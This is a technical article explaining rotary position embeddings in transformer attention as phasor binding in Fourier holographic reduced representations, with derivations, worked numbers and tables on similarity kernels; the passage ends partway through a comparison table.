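# Rotary position embeddings as phasor binding in Fourier holographic reduced representations

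## Attention scores, phasors and vector binding

Rotary position embedding (RoPE) gives a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models, the order of the words in its input. The network rotates certain vectors by an angle proportional to each word's position. Fourier holographic reduced representations (FHRR) come from a different field, where Tony Plate developed them in the 1990s to store structured facts, such as who did what to whom, in a single long vector. Both methods use element-by-element multiplication of complex numbers. Researchers in Plate's field call this operation binding and have studied for some thirty years what information it preserves and loses. If their results carry over to RoPE, they should predict how a word's content and position combine when a transformer compares two words, and how much of the position one could recover.

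### How an attention head computes a score

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network keeps one vector x_m for the token at each position m. An attention head is a unit that moves information between positions. It multiplies every x_m by three learned matrices to get a query q_m = W_q x_m, a key k_m = W_k x_m and a value v_m = W_v x_m. The score for a pair of tokens is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, q_m · k_n. Su, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *RoFormer*, the paper that presented RoPE, write the remaining steps in two lines:

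a_mn = exp(q_m · k_n / √d) / Σ_j exp(q_m · k_j / √d)

o_m = Σ_n a_mn v_n

Here d is the number of coordinates in a query. The first line is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. For example, scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The second line multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results, and the head passes on this sum for position m.

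The two lines don't depend on a token's position. Without some extra signal, "dog" enters the first layer as the same vector in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", so it has the same key and gets the same score against the query for "bites". The output for "bites" is then the same in both sentences, because it is a sum of the same three terms in a different order. Su and colleagues call this "position-agnostic".

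Models that generate text from left to right apply a causal mask, which removes every token after position m from the sum for position m. In the first layer, the mask doesn't change any individual score, but it changes which scores enter the softmax, and this already carries some information about order. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) finds that the mask gives earlier tokens increasing influence over successive layers. A transformer with no explicit position encoding (NoPE) can therefore still pick up order indirectly.

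The original transformer adds a position vector p_m to x_m before the head forms queries and keys. The score then expands into four terms, one pairing content with content, two pairing content with position, and one pairing position with position. Most of the relative position schemes that Su and colleagues review rewrite or drop some of these terms. RoPE instead encodes position by multiplication.

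### Complex numbers as lengths and angles

A complex number z = a + ib is a point in the plane with coordinates (a, b). It has a length r = √(a² + b²) and an angle φ, also called its phase, and one can write it as r e^(iφ), where e^(iφ) is shorthand for cos φ + i sin φ. The rule for multiplying two of them is (a + ib)(c + id) = (ac − bd) + i(ad + bc), which looks like nothing much until one puts it in terms of lengths and angles:

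r e^(iφ) · s e^(iψ) = rs e^(i(φ+ψ))

Multiplying two complex numbers multiplies their lengths and adds their angles. For example, 3 + 4i has length 5 and an angle of about 53°, and i has length 1 and an angle of 90°. Their product, −4 + 3i, has length 5 and an angle of about 143°. A complex number of length 1 is called a phasor, and its angle describes it completely. Multiplying by a phasor rotates a number without changing its length.

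The conjugate of a + ib is a − ib. It has the same length and the opposite angle, so a phasor times its conjugate has length one and angle zero, which makes it the number 1. Multiplying by a phasor's conjugate therefore exactly undoes the phasor's rotation.

Multiplying a + ib by the conjugate of c + id gives a number whose real part is ac + bd, the dot product of (a, b) and (c, d). If the two numbers have lengths r and s and angles φ and ψ, this real part equals rs cos(φ − ψ). The dot product of two real vectors with an even number of coordinates is therefore a sum of such cosines, one for each pair of coordinates, each weighted by the product of the two lengths.

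### Binding, bundling and similarity

FHRR belongs to a family of schemes called vector symbolic architectures (VSAs) or hyperdimensional computing. A VSA represents each symbol as a vector of hundreds or thousands of elements, usually random, and builds structures from these vectors with a few fixed operations that need no training. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to the late 1980s, when critics of neural networks argued that the networks could not represent how the parts of a thought fit together.

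The simplest way to put several items in one vector is to add them, which is called bundling. The sum stays similar to each item, as measured by a dot product or a normalised dot product. But the sum doesn't preserve how the items were grouped. *Holographic Reduced Representations* (Plate, 1995) gives the example of a red circle and a blue triangle. If each object is the sum of its colour and its shape, adding these two objects gives the same vector as adding a red triangle and a blue circle.

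Binding is the repair. It combines two vectors into a third of the same size, one that resembles neither input but depends on both, and unbinding recovers one of the two from the result with the help of the other. To represent "Mark ate the fish", Plate binds a vector for the role of eater to the vector for Mark, binds a vector for the role of thing eaten to the vector for the fish, adds both products to a vector for eating, and divides by √3 to keep the length near one:

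s = (eat + agent ⊛ mark + object ⊛ fish) / √3

The symbol ⊛ denotes Plate's binding operation. To find who ate, one unbinds s with the agent role and compares the result with every vector in a stored vocabulary, a step known as clean-up. In Plate's simulation with 512-element vectors, the best match was Mark with a dot product of 0.62, followed by John with 0.47 and Paul with 0.41. John and Paul scored high mostly because Plate built the vectors for all three people from shared components for "being" and "person". Mark and John already had a similarity of 0.78, so a result that matches Mark at 0.62 should match John at about 0.78 × 0.62 = 0.48. When Plate looked for the object of "John ate", which has none, the best match in the vocabulary reached only 0.07.

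Plate also tried unbinding with a generic agent vector that was only similar to the agent role for eating. Mark was still the best match, with a score of 0.40. A cue that is nearly right retrieves a weaker copy of the right answer, which matters when the cues are positions because neighbouring positions have similar vectors.

Order within the structure matters too. "John saw the fish" and "The fish saw John" contain the same symbols, yet their vectors had a similarity of only 0.33, against 0.71 between "John saw the fish" and "John saw Mark". According to Kleyko and colleagues, for most kinds of binding, the similarity between two bound pairs is the product of the similarities between their parts, provided the two inputs are independent of each other. Bound pairs are therefore similar only if both parts match, whereas bundled vectors are similar if they share any part.

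### From circular convolution to phasors

Earlier schemes had bound two vectors by their outer product, the table of all products of an element of one with an element of the other. That works but turns two vectors of n elements into n² numbers, and binding again makes it n³. Plate's holographic reduced representations (HRR) squeeze the table back to n numbers by summing along its diagonals, with wrap-around at the edges. This is circular convolution:

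(a ⊛ b)_t = Σ_k a_(t−k) b_k

with subscripts counted modulo n. For n = 3 the first element is a_0 b_0 + a_2 b_1 + a_1 b_2. The compression has a price. Unbinding uses an approximate inverse, which is the role vector with its elements in reversed order, and the recovered vector is a noisy version of the original. By Plate's account a 512-element vector can comfortably hold three pairs out of a vocabulary of 1,024 items, in the sense that it stores enough to recognise each item and not enough to reconstruct it.

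The discrete Fourier transform makes all this much simpler. It rewrites a vector x as n complex numbers, each one measuring how strongly x oscillates at a particular frequency:

F_j(x) = Σ_t x_t e^(−2πijt/n)

Apply it to a convolution and write l for t − k. The exponential e^(−2πijt/n) splits into e^(−2πijl/n) times e^(−2πijk/n), and the wrap-around does no harm, because shifting an index by n changes the angle by whole turns. The double sum then falls apart into a sum over l that contains only a and a sum over k that contains only b:

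F_j(a ⊛ b) = F_j(a) · F_j(b)

The Fourier transform turns a convolution, which combines every element of a with every element of b, into n separate multiplications. Suppose element j of the transformed role vector has length r and angle φ. Undoing the multiplication exactly requires multiplying by a number with length 1/r and angle −φ. The approximate inverse has the correct angle but length r instead of 1/r, and this error is the source of the noise in HRR. *Learning with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2021) also notes that the two inverses differ only in length.

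Plate advises against using the exact inverse for ordinary random vectors. Where r is small, 1/r is large and magnifies any noise or unrelated material in that element. Where r is zero, the inverse does not exist. It is better to choose vectors for which r = 1 everywhere, because then 1/r = r and the approximate inverse is exact.

FHRR takes that step and stays in the transformed space. Its basic vectors are lists of phasors with angles chosen at random from the full circle. Binding, written ⊙, multiplies the vectors element by element, which adds their angles. Unbinding multiplies by the conjugate, which subtracts angles. If one element of a has an angle of 40° and the matching element of b has 100°, the bound vector has 140° there, and subtracting 40° recovers exactly 100°. Bundling is still addition, though a sum of phasors generally isn't a phasor. Some versions then reset each element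 to length one, which Orchard, Furlong and Simone (2024), in *Efficient Hyperdimensional Computing with Spiking Phasors*, identify as one source of lost information.

Unbinding is exact only for a single bound pair. Multiplying the bundle s = a ⊙ b + c ⊙ d by the conjugate of a gives b plus a leftover term, conj(a) ⊙ c ⊙ d. This term is tolerable because its angles are effectively random, and random phasor vectors have almost no similarity to one another.

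*Integer Factorization with Compositional Distributed Representations* (Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues, 2022) defines the FHRR similarity of two vectors as the real part of their complex inner product divided by n, the number of elements. For phasors, this is the average cosine of the n angle differences. If the angles are random, each cosine has mean zero and variance one half, so the similarity has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√(2n). The standard deviation is about 0.03 for 512 elements and 0.125 for 32 elements, the number in a 64-coordinate query once its coordinates are paired. Attention heads are small by the standards of this field, so arguments that rely on near-orthogonality are weaker for them.

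FHRR binding is commutative, so a ⊙ b equals b ⊙ a, which seems awkward for anything to do with word order. Chung, Lillemark and colleagues (2026), in *Vector-Space Projection and Unified Complex-Valued Acceleration for Scaling Matrix-Based Brain-Inspired Representations*, treat this as a serious defect for sequences and graphs, and replace each phasor with a small matrix so that the order of the factors matters. A less drastic remedy, which Plate already used for short sequences, is to give each position its own vector and bind every item to the vector for its position. Swapping the two factors is then harmless, because one is always an item and the other always a position.

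### Rotary position embedding as an operation

RoPE likewise attaches a position to a vector by multiplication. Take a head whose queries and keys have d coordinates, with d even, and group the coordinates into d/2 pairs. Each pair is a component: one complex number, indexed by c, with the first coordinate as its real part and the second as its imaginary part. Every component has a fixed frequency

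θ_c = b^(−2(c−1)/d), for c = 1, …, d/2

where the base b is usually 10,000. For a query at position m, RoPE multiplies each component q_c by the phasor e^(imθ_c). For a key at position n, it multiplies k_c by e^(inθ_c). In real coordinates the first of these is the familiar rotation

(x, y) → (x cos mθ_c − y sin mθ_c, x sin mθ_c + y cos mθ_c)

and hence the name, as Su explained in the original blog post, available in English as *Transformer Upgrade Path*. The head then takes dot products as before. Because a dot product responds to the angle between two vectors and not to the direction of either, rotating both leaves a score in which position matters only through the offset m − n.

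Suppose the first component of a query is the pair (3, 4) and the token is at position 2. The first frequency is θ_1 = 1, so the rotation is by 2 radians, or about 115°. With cos 2 ≈ −0.416 and sin 2 ≈ 0.909, the pair becomes roughly (−4.89, 1.06), and its length is still 5. If the same pair were the seventeenth component of a 64-coordinate query, where θ_17 = 0.01, the rotation at position 2 would be only 0.02 radians, and the pair would barely move, to about (2.92, 4.06).

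The components rotate at different speeds by design. In this 64-coordinate head, the first completes a full turn about every 6.3 tokens, the seventeenth every 628, and the last about every 47,000. According to *Short Data, Long Context* (2026), the fast components separate neighbouring tokens and the slow ones register long distances. A single fast component could not do both, because its angles nearly repeat after one full turn.

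Rotary embeddings rotate the queries and keys but not the values. As *Translution* (2025) sets out, the head forms queries and keys, rotates both, takes their scaled dot products, applies the softmax, and uses the resulting weights to sum the unrotated values. Within that head, position therefore affects how much each value contributes to the sum but does not directly change the value itself. The rotation also happens in every layer, whereas the older additive scheme added position vectors to the token embeddings once, at the start.

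Implementations differ in which coordinates they pair. *RoFormer* pairs neighbours, the first with the second and the third with the fourth. Others, including *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), split the vector in half and pair the first coordinate of one half with the first of the other, and so on. A 2021 post by the research group EleutherAI gives code for both conventions. The choice has no mathematical consequence, since it only relabels coordinates that the network learns anyway, but anyone reading components out of a trained model will get meaningless results if they use the wrong pairing.

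The same post gives some of the early evidence for adopting RoPE. In language models of about 125 million parameters, RoPE reached a validation loss (prediction error, where lower is better) of 2.759, against 2.809 for learned absolute positions and 2.801 for the relative scheme of Google's T5 model. In models of about 1.4 billion parameters, trained on different data, the losses were 2.173, 2.240 and 2.223, in the same order. The gains are modest, but RoPE added only 1 to 3 percent to running time. *LongEmbed* (2024) lists the LLaMA and Qwen families among the models that use RoPE, and *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls it a core component of modern transformers for language, vision and 3D data.

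RoPE multiplies the query at position m, element by element, by a vector of phasors, e^(imθ_1) up to e^(imθ_(d/2)). Each entry is the m-th power of the corresponding entry for position 1, so raising the entries of one fixed vector to different powers gives the code for every position. Plate had suggested generating the position cues for his sequences in the same way.

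## Fractional power encoding and its similarity kernel

Plate got the cue vectors for all the positions in a sequence from a single vector. In 1992, Plate, in *Holographic Recurrent Networks*, stored the sequence "abc" as

s = a + b ⊛ k + c ⊛ k²

where k² stands for k ⊛ k. To read the third item, one unbinds k twice, which leaves c plus the leftovers a ⊛ k⁻² and b ⊛ k⁻¹. The leftovers resemble nothing in the vocabulary, so clean-up picks c. Plate compares this to the method of loci, the old trick of memorising a list by placing its items along a familiar walk.

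The vector k can't be arbitrary. If one element of its Fourier transform has length 1.1, the same element of k⁵⁰ has length 117, and an element of length 0.9 shrinks to 0.005. Only elements of length one survive repeated binding, and FHRR vectors consist of nothing else. Write such a base vector as z = (e^(iφ_1), …, e^(iφ_n)). Each binding with z adds φ_j to the angle of element j, so m copies of z bound together have the elements e^(iφ_j m). Nothing in this expression requires m to be a whole number. Fractional power encoding (FPE) therefore allows any real number r as the exponent:

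z(r) = (e^(iφ_1 r), …, e^(iφ_n r))

Adding numbers now becomes binding vectors, because for every element

e^(iφ_j r1) · e^(iφ_j r2) = e^(iφ_j (r1 + r2))

and so z(r1) ⊙ z(r2) = z(r1 + r2). Binding the code for 2.5 with the code for 1.2 gives the code for 3.7, without anyone having to decode either number. The code for 0 is a vector of ones, and z(−r) is the conjugate of z(r), so unbinding subtracts.

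A phasor's fractional powers depend on which angle is used to represent it. Angles of 270° and −90° describe the same phasor, but halving them gives 135° and −45°, which point in opposite directions. The encoding therefore has to fix each angle, usually between −π and π. The choice makes no difference at a whole-number position m, since adding a full turn to φ_j adds m full turns to φ_j m. Vectors of +1s and −1s, which many VSAs use, don't work at all. *Computing on Functions Using Randomized Vector Representations* (Frady, Kleyko and colleagues, 2021) points out that all even powers of such a vector are the same and its fractional powers are complex-valued.

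Encoding a number this way takes little computation. In *HyperSpace*, a software framework for storing spatial data in VSAs, Snyder, Capodieci and colleagues (2026) report that the number of steps in FHRR is proportional to the vector's length. Plate's original format also needs Fourier transforms. Avoiding them barely reduced total running time, because comparing vectors and cleaning them up took most of it.

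### Similarity as an average of cosines

In the FHRR similarity of z(r1) and z(r2), element j contributes

e^(iφ_j r1) · e^(−iφ_j r2) = e^(iφ_j (r1 − r2))

The two numbers now appear only through their difference d = r1 − r2. Taking the real part and averaging over the elements gives the kernel, as Voelker (2020), in *A short letter on the dot product between rotated Fourier transforms*, derives it:

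K(d) = (1/n) Σ_j cos(φ_j d)

For a vector with three elements and base phases of 0.5, −2 and 3 radians, positions 7 and 6 have a similarity of (0.88 − 0.42 − 0.99)/3, or about −0.18, and so do positions 107 and 106. Frady and colleagues define the kernel as a limit for long vectors, but with phasors the similarity depends only on d, exactly, at any length, and the number of elements affects only the shape of K.

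### Bochner's theorem

Every FPE kernel is an average of cosines. By Bochner's theorem (1932), a continuous function of d can be a similarity kernel if and only if it is a mixture of waves with nonnegative weights.

"Can be a similarity kernel" has a precise meaning here. Bundle some encoded points r_a with real weights α_a. The squared length of the bundle, divided by n, is

Σ_a Σ_b α_a α_b K(r_a − r_b)

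and a squared length can't be negative. Mathematicians call K positive definite if this sum is never negative, whatever the points and weights. The theorem then states that every continuous positive definite K with K(0) = 1 has the form

K(d) = ∫ p(φ) e^(iφd) dφ

for some probability distribution p, which may also sit on a few isolated values. In FPE, p is the distribution of the base phases. If one draws n phases from p, the average of their cosines approaches K(d) as n grows. One can also start from the kernel: choose one, take its Fourier transform to find p, and draw phases from it. Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, used random features of this kind in 2007 to speed up the training of kernel methods. They did not bind the resulting vectors together, and Frady and colleagues build on that missing step.

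The theorem also excludes some kernels that might seem useful, such as one that treats positions up to five steps apart as identical and all others as unrelated. A similarity of 1 at one step requires cos φ_j = 1 for every element, so every φ_j is zero and all positions have the same code.

### Choosing the kernel's shape

The usual way to make an FHRR vector is to draw its phases uniformly between −π and π. The kernel is then

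K(d) = (1/2π) ∫ cos(φd) dφ = sin(πd)/(πd)

with the integral running from −π to π. This is the sinc function. It equals 1 at d = 0, about 0.64 at half a step and 0 at one step. After that it ripples with shrinking height, reaching −0.21 at one and a half steps and returning to zero at every whole number. People in the field had guessed that the kernel was Gaussian until Voelker worked it out. Frady and colleagues prove that uniform phases give the same kernel for three different binding operations, including Plate's circular convolution.

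With these phases, positions 1 and 2 are as dissimilar as positions 1 and 1,000. That suits Plate's "abc", where a cue for position 2 should not retrieve the item at position 3, but it does not suit tasks where nearby positions should be similar. Multiplying all the phases by a factor β below one turns z(r) into z(βr) and the kernel into sinc(βd), which is wider by a factor of 1/β. Kleyko and colleagues use β in this way to set the kernel's width. Plate had already done the same, using k to the power 0.06, to make a network draw handwritten digits as pen movements of 100 steps. If the phases of k are uniform, neighbouring steps then have a similarity of 0.994, and the kernel first reaches zero after about 17 steps.

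Phases drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ give a Gaussian kernel, exp(−σ²d²/2). Phases from a Cauchy distribution of width γ, which has much heavier tails, give the Laplace kernel exp(−γ|d|). A phase density proportional to a squared sinc gives a triangular kernel that falls linearly to zero and stays there. Frady and colleagues simulated all three kernels with 1,024 elements, and the averages over 100 runs were very close to the intended curves.

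The curves cannot match perfectly, because the phases have to stay between −π and π. For a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 this hardly matters, since only 0.2 percent of the normal distribution lies outside this range. For a Laplace kernel with γ = 1, about a fifth of the Cauchy distribution does. Wider kernels of either type have less of their distribution outside the range. The Laplace kernel's sharp point at d = 0 comes from the missing high frequencies, so the actual kernel has a rounded top.

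RoPE's frequencies also act as base phases, but they are all positive and are fixed, not drawn at random. Their sign does not affect K, because cos(−x) = cos x. Bochner's theorem also applies to fixed phases, with p placing a weight of 1/n on each.

In spatial codes, the arrangement of the frequencies affects the similarity kernel. Binding powers of two base vectors, one for each axis, encodes a point in the plane, so (3, 7) becomes x³ ⊙ y⁷. Binding this with x² ⊙ y gives x⁵ ⊙ y⁸, the code for (5, 8). *A Grid Cell-Inspired Structured Vector Algebra for Cognitive Maps* (Krausse, Neftci and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes binding as vector addition in the encoded space. If both axes have independent uniform phases, the kernel is the product of two sinc functions and depends on direction. At a distance of one unit, the similarity is 0 along an axis and 0.13 along the diagonal.

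Chouinard (2026), in *Neurally-plausible radial basis kernels using distributed Fourier embeddings*, shows how to make similarity depend on distance alone. Each element's phases for the different axes are treated as the coordinates of a vector, and these vectors are distributed equally in all directions. The distribution of their lengths then determines the kernel. A popular scheme draws the lengths uniformly, but Chouinard finds that its kernel widens with every added dimension until, in the limit, all points have a similarity of 1. This happens because a random vector in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given displacement, so the displacement hardly changes the elements' angles. A Gaussian kernel avoids this because its vectors get longer as the number of dimensions grows.

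Krausse and colleagues space their frequencies geometrically, as RoPE does. Their model is based on grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. In rats, the spacing grows by a factor of about 1.42 from one group of grid cells to the next. The corresponding factor in a 64-coordinate RoPE head is 1.33. Each pattern in their model repeats across the plane, but patterns of different scales all line up only at the encoded point, so their sum has a single central peak. RoPE's kernel also has its maximum at offset zero, but this doesn't determine how it falls off at larger offsets.

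### Kernels that repeat

Fractional power encoding can represent cyclic quantities, such as weekdays or compass directions, if every base phase is a multiple of 2π/l. Each element of z is then an l-th root of unity. Moving l steps adds only whole turns to the angles, so z(r + l) = z(r) and the kernel repeats every l steps. If all l roots occur equally often, K equals 1 at multiples of l and 0 at every other whole number. With l = 7, for example, Monday has the same code every week and zero similarity to the other days.

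*Computing with Residue Numbers in High-Dimensional Representation* (Kymn, Kleyko and colleagues, 2023) binds several such codes together to get a much longer period. If the codes have periods 3, 5 and 7, the number 20 leaves remainders of 2, 0 and 6, and no other whole number from 0 to 104 leaves the same three. The bound code therefore repeats only after 3 × 5 × 7 = 105 steps. Its kernel is the product of the separate kernels, so two whole numbers have similar codes only if all their remainders match. Identifying a number takes only 3 + 5 + 7 = 15 reference vectors instead of 105, provided one can split the bound code into its factors.

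RoPE's rotations don't repeat exactly. The fastest component turns by one radian per token, and because π is irrational, no whole number of radians makes a whole number of turns. But after 44 tokens this component has made 7.003 turns, so the slower components must distinguish positions 44 tokens apart.

### Shifting a function by binding

A bundle of position codes can represent a whole function. Give each point r_k a weight α_k and add up the codes:

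y = Σ_k α_k z(r_k)

Comparing y with z(s), by the same similarity as before, gives

f(s) = Σ_k α_k K(s − r_k)

which is a copy of the kernel at each r_k, scaled by its weight. With a narrow Gaussian kernel and weights of 2 at position 3 and 1 at position 10, f has a tall peak at 3 and a lower one at 10. Frady and colleagues call this scheme a vector function architecture. With uniform phases, it can represent functions that oscillate no faster than half a cycle per unit.

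The main theorem of their paper lists what the vector operations do to these functions. Bundling two vectors adds their functions, and binding a function's vector with z(r) shifts the function by r. The proof of the shift is short. Binding turns every z(r_k) into z(r_k + r), so the read-out at s becomes

Σ_k α_k K(s − r_k − r) = f(s − r)

Binding the example with z(4) moves the peaks from 3 and 10 to 7 and 14. The theorem as printed gives the shifted function as f(x + r), but under the paper's own read-out rule, f(x + r) is the result of unbinding.

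The shift does not even require y to be a bundle of position codes. For any complex vector y, the read-out at s after binding with z(r) is

(1/n) Re Σ_j y_j e^(iφ_j r) e^(−iφ_j s) = (1/n) Re Σ_j y_j e^(−iφ_j (s − r))

The right-hand side is the original read-out at s − r. The elements of y, like the components of a key, can have any lengths and angles.

Binding two function vectors convolves the functions: it produces every pairwise sum of their points, each weighted by the product of the two weights. For example, with uniform phases, bundling the codes for 1 to 6 with weights of 1/6 represents a die. Binding the resulting vector with itself represents the total of two dice. If the vectors are long enough, the read-out at 7 is close to the correct probability, 1/6.

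Frady and colleagues demonstrate shifting with pictures of letters. They encode each pixel's location, weight the encoding by the pixel's brightness, and bundle the results into one vector per letter. Binding shifts a letter into place, and one more binding shifts the entire scene. The images measure 56 by 56 pixels and the phases come from the 56th roots of unity, so a letter shifted past one edge reappears at the opposite edge.

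### Error at the size of an attention head

The actual kernel approaches these shapes only as vectors get longer. Frady and colleagues measured the error between the intended and actual kernels for vectors of 64 to 2,048 elements. An attention head has 32 or 64 components, which is at or below the bottom of that range.

The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Each cos(φ_j d) has mean K(d). Since cos² x = (1 + cos 2x)/2, its square has mean (1 + K(2d))/2. Averaging over n independent phases divides the variance by n:

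Var = [1 + K(2d) − 2K(d)²] / (2n)

*On the Error of Random Fourier Features* (2015) gives this formula in terms of the number of real coordinates, which is 2n. *On Bochner's and Polya's Characterizations of Positive-Definite Kernels* (2016) gives a simpler one, 1 − K(d)² for a single element, which also counts the error in the imaginary part. The error is zero at d = 0. Far from the peak, where K is near zero, the standard deviation is 1/√(2n), the same as for unrelated random vectors.

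| Elements n | Typical error far from the peak | Largest chance similarity among 1,000 unrelated positions |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.125 | about 0.4 |
| 64 | 0.088 | about 0.3 |
| 512 | 0.031 | about 0.1 |
| 2,048 | 0.016 | about 0.05 |

The last column treats the errors as roughly normal and independent. With 32 elements and random uniform phases, some unrelated position will probably reach a similarity of 0.4, while two positions half a step apart should only have 0.64. Halving the error takes four times as many elements. Frady and colleagues describe the error as falling exponentially with n, which doesn't fit this formula. The probability that the error exceeds a fixed amount does fall exponentially. Far from the peak, the error exceeds 0.1 about a quarter of the time with 64 elements and practically never with 2,048.

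Their experiments also included estimating a probability density from 81 samples. Vectors of 32 elements gave a decent overall curve but put too much probability in the tails. With 512 elements, the tails were nearly right too. A vector the size of an attention head can apparently represent the broad shape of a function, but the errors are worst where the function should be close to zero.

These figures apply to random phases. RoPE uses the same fixed frequencies in every head of a model, so its kernel has no sampling error and can be computed exactly as a sum of 32 or 64 cosines. The sum still has few terms, and they are not guaranteed to cancel at long distances.

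Training can make up for some of the shortage. Plate trained small convolution-based networks on 12 sequences of length four, drawn from three symbols. He then fixed the weights and had the network learn only one input code for each new sequence. With 16 hidden units, it could produce around 90 percent of new sequences up to length 12. Plate put the capacity at over 1 bit per hidden unit, compared with about 0.1 bit per element for random vectors. An attention head's queries and keys are also learned, so estimates for random vectors may understate their capacity. The frequencies in standard RoPE are fixed, so the head has to learn queries and keys that suit them.

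## The rotary attention score written as binding and unbinding

Let z = (e^(iθ_1), …, e^(iθ_(d/2))) be the vector of phasors that RoPE applies at position 1. At position m, RoPE applies z^m, which is a fractional power code with a whole-number exponent. Rotating a query therefore binds it to that code. The head then compares the rotated query q ⊙ z^m with the rotated key k ⊙ z^n.

### The derivation

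The dot product of two coordinate pairs is the real part of one complex number times the conjugate of the other. Summed over components, the score is

S = Re Σ_c (q_c z_c^m) · conj(k_c z_c^n)

The conjugate of a product is the product of the conjugates, and the conjugate of the phasor z_c^n is z_c^(−n):

S = Re Σ_c q_c conj(k_c) · z_c^m z_c^(−n)

Now write w_c = q_c conj(k_c) for the content product and r = m − n for the offset:

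S = Re Σ_c w_c e^(irθ_c)

RoPE binds the query to its position code z^m and the key to its position code z^n. The dot product then conjugates the key, which turns z^n into z^(−n). Multiplying by z^(−n) is how FHRR unbinds the code for position n, so the two position codes combine into z^(m−n). This unbinding needs no extra step, because a real dot product written in complex form always conjugates one of the two vectors.

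According to a general VSA rule listed by Frady and colleagues, a factor bound to one side of an inner product can move to the other side as its inverse. We can therefore compute the score by comparing q ⊙ z^r with k, or q with k ⊙ z^(−r). We can also put all the content on one side. By the read-out rule for function vectors, conj(w) represents a function of the offset, and the score is the number of components times that function's value at r. In a 64-coordinate head, 32 complex numbers determine the score of a given query and key at every offset.

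Absolute positions cancel because moving both tokens by 1,000 places multiplies each term by z_c^1000 z_c^(−1000), which is 1. This applies only to the positions that RoPE encodes. The causal mask leaves traces of absolute position in the token vectors of deeper layers, and these traces enter the score through w. *A Circular Argument* (van de Geijn, Lüddecke and colleagues, 2025), a paper on position encodings for vision models, therefore questions how relative RoPE is.

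The score is easier to read with lengths and angles. If q_c has phase α_c and k_c has phase β_c, then

S = Σ_c |q_c| |k_c| cos(rθ_c + α_c − β_c)

Chachamovits (2026), in *Phase Structure in Rotary Attention*, presents the same formula as standard algebra. Content affects the score through the lengths, which determine how much each component counts, and the phases, which determine where it peaks. Component c is largest at r = (β_c − α_c)/θ_c and again every 2π/θ_c tokens. If a head adds 3θ_c to the phase of every query component, the score is the same as if the query's token were three places later, so a head can use content phase as a substitute for position.

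Chachamovits also shows that if every component is within ε radians of its peak, the score is at least 1 − ε²/2 times its maximum for those lengths. For ε = 0.5, that is 87.5 percent. The bound does not apply to the attention weight, which also depends on the other keys' scores.

Replacing the cosines in the formula with sines gives the imaginary part of the same sum. *Beyond Real* (Liu, Song et al., 2026) argues that standard RoPE discards this part and so loses information that could help over long contexts. FHRR discards it too, since its similarity measure keeps only the real part. A cosine has the same value 0.5 radians before and after its peak, but the sine has opposite signs at those two points.

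### Two components at several offsets

Take a head with only two components, θ_1 = 1 and θ_2 = 0.01, and a query with the components 2 and 3, both at phase zero. The first key has the components 1 and 1. The second key differs only in its first component, which has a phase of 2 radians. Their scores are

S_1 = 2 cos(r) + 3 cos(0.01r)

S_2 = 2 cos(r − 2) + 3 cos(0.01r)

| Offset r | Fast part, first key | Fast part, second key | Slow part, both keys | S_1 | S_2 |
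|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | −0.83 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 3.00 | 4.08 | 4.08 |
| 2 | −0.83 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.17 | 5.00 |
| 3 | −1.98 | 1.08 | 3.00 | 1.02 | 4.08 |
| 44 | 2.00 | −0.80 | 2.71 | 4.71 | 1.91 |
| 46 | −0.86 | 2.00 | 2.69 | 1.82 | 4.69 |
| 314 | 1.97 | −1.11 | −3.00 | −1.03 | −4.11 |

The second key scores highest when it is two tokens before the query. With the query at position 7 and this key at position 5, the query's fast component has an angle of 7 radians, and the key's has an angle of 2 + 5 = 7 radians. At positions 107 and 105, both angles are 107 radians. The score is 5.00 in both cases.

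The slow component barely changes over the first few tokens, so it contributes about 3 to both keys' scores. At 44 tokens the fast component has almost returned to its starting angle, and only the slow one lowers the first key's score, from 5.00 to 4.71. At 314 tokens the slow component has made half a turn and contributes about −3 to both scores.

### Adding a position instead

The original transformer uses the same kind of phasors but adds them. In the complex notation of van de Geijn and colleagues, its encoding of a vector x at position p is x + z^p, whereas RoPE turns a query q into q ⊙ z^p. In VSA terms, the first is bundling and the second is binding. Leaving out the learned matrices, the comparison of a + z^m with b + z^n gives the familiar four terms:

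Re Σ_c [a_c conj(b_c) + a_c z_c^(−n) + z_c^m conj(b_c) + z_c^(m−n)]

When position embeddings are added to token embeddings, no term in the attention score contains the query content, the key content and the offset together. The RoPE score has one term per component, and each term contains all three. Suppose a query should match "cat" three tokens back. With addition, "cat" at the wrong position and the wrong word at the right position each add to the score separately. With binding, each component's contribution depends on content and offset together.

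*Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) describes the same contrast for the full table of query-key scores. A contribution that depends only on the offset is constant along each diagonal of this table. Additive encodings add such a pattern to the content scores, while RoPE multiplies the content scores by such a pattern, entry by entry. Each component has its own frequency and therefore its own pattern, so the multiplication happens within each component, and the full table is the sum of the 32 or 64 products.

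*CRoPE* (Lou and Xu, 2026) gives a task that shows why the difference matters. The token "next" should attend to the token after it, and "nexnext" to the one after that, so the right key depends on both the query's position and its content. In RoPE, one layer can do this by setting the query phases to multiples of θ_c and all key phases to zero. Lou and Xu use −θ_c for "next", but under the usual sign convention this selects the preceding token, and selecting the following one requires +θ_c.

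They also argue that a single layer with added positions cannot do the task at all. That is too strong. Let the query at position i carry the number i + s, where its content supplies the step s, and let the key at position j carry j and j². The head can then compute

(i + s)j − j²/2 = (i + s)²/2 − (j − i − s)²/2

which is largest at j = i + s. This needs position vectors from which a linear map can extract j and j², and these numbers grow with the length of the text. It could work up to some fixed length. RoPE needs no such arrangement and gives the same result at any absolute position.

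### Where the correspondence holds and where it fails

| Aspect | FHRR with fractional power encoding | RoPE attention | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position code | Powers of one phasor vector | Powers of one phasor vector | Exact |
| Attaching a position | Element-wise multiplication | Element-wise multiplication | Exact |
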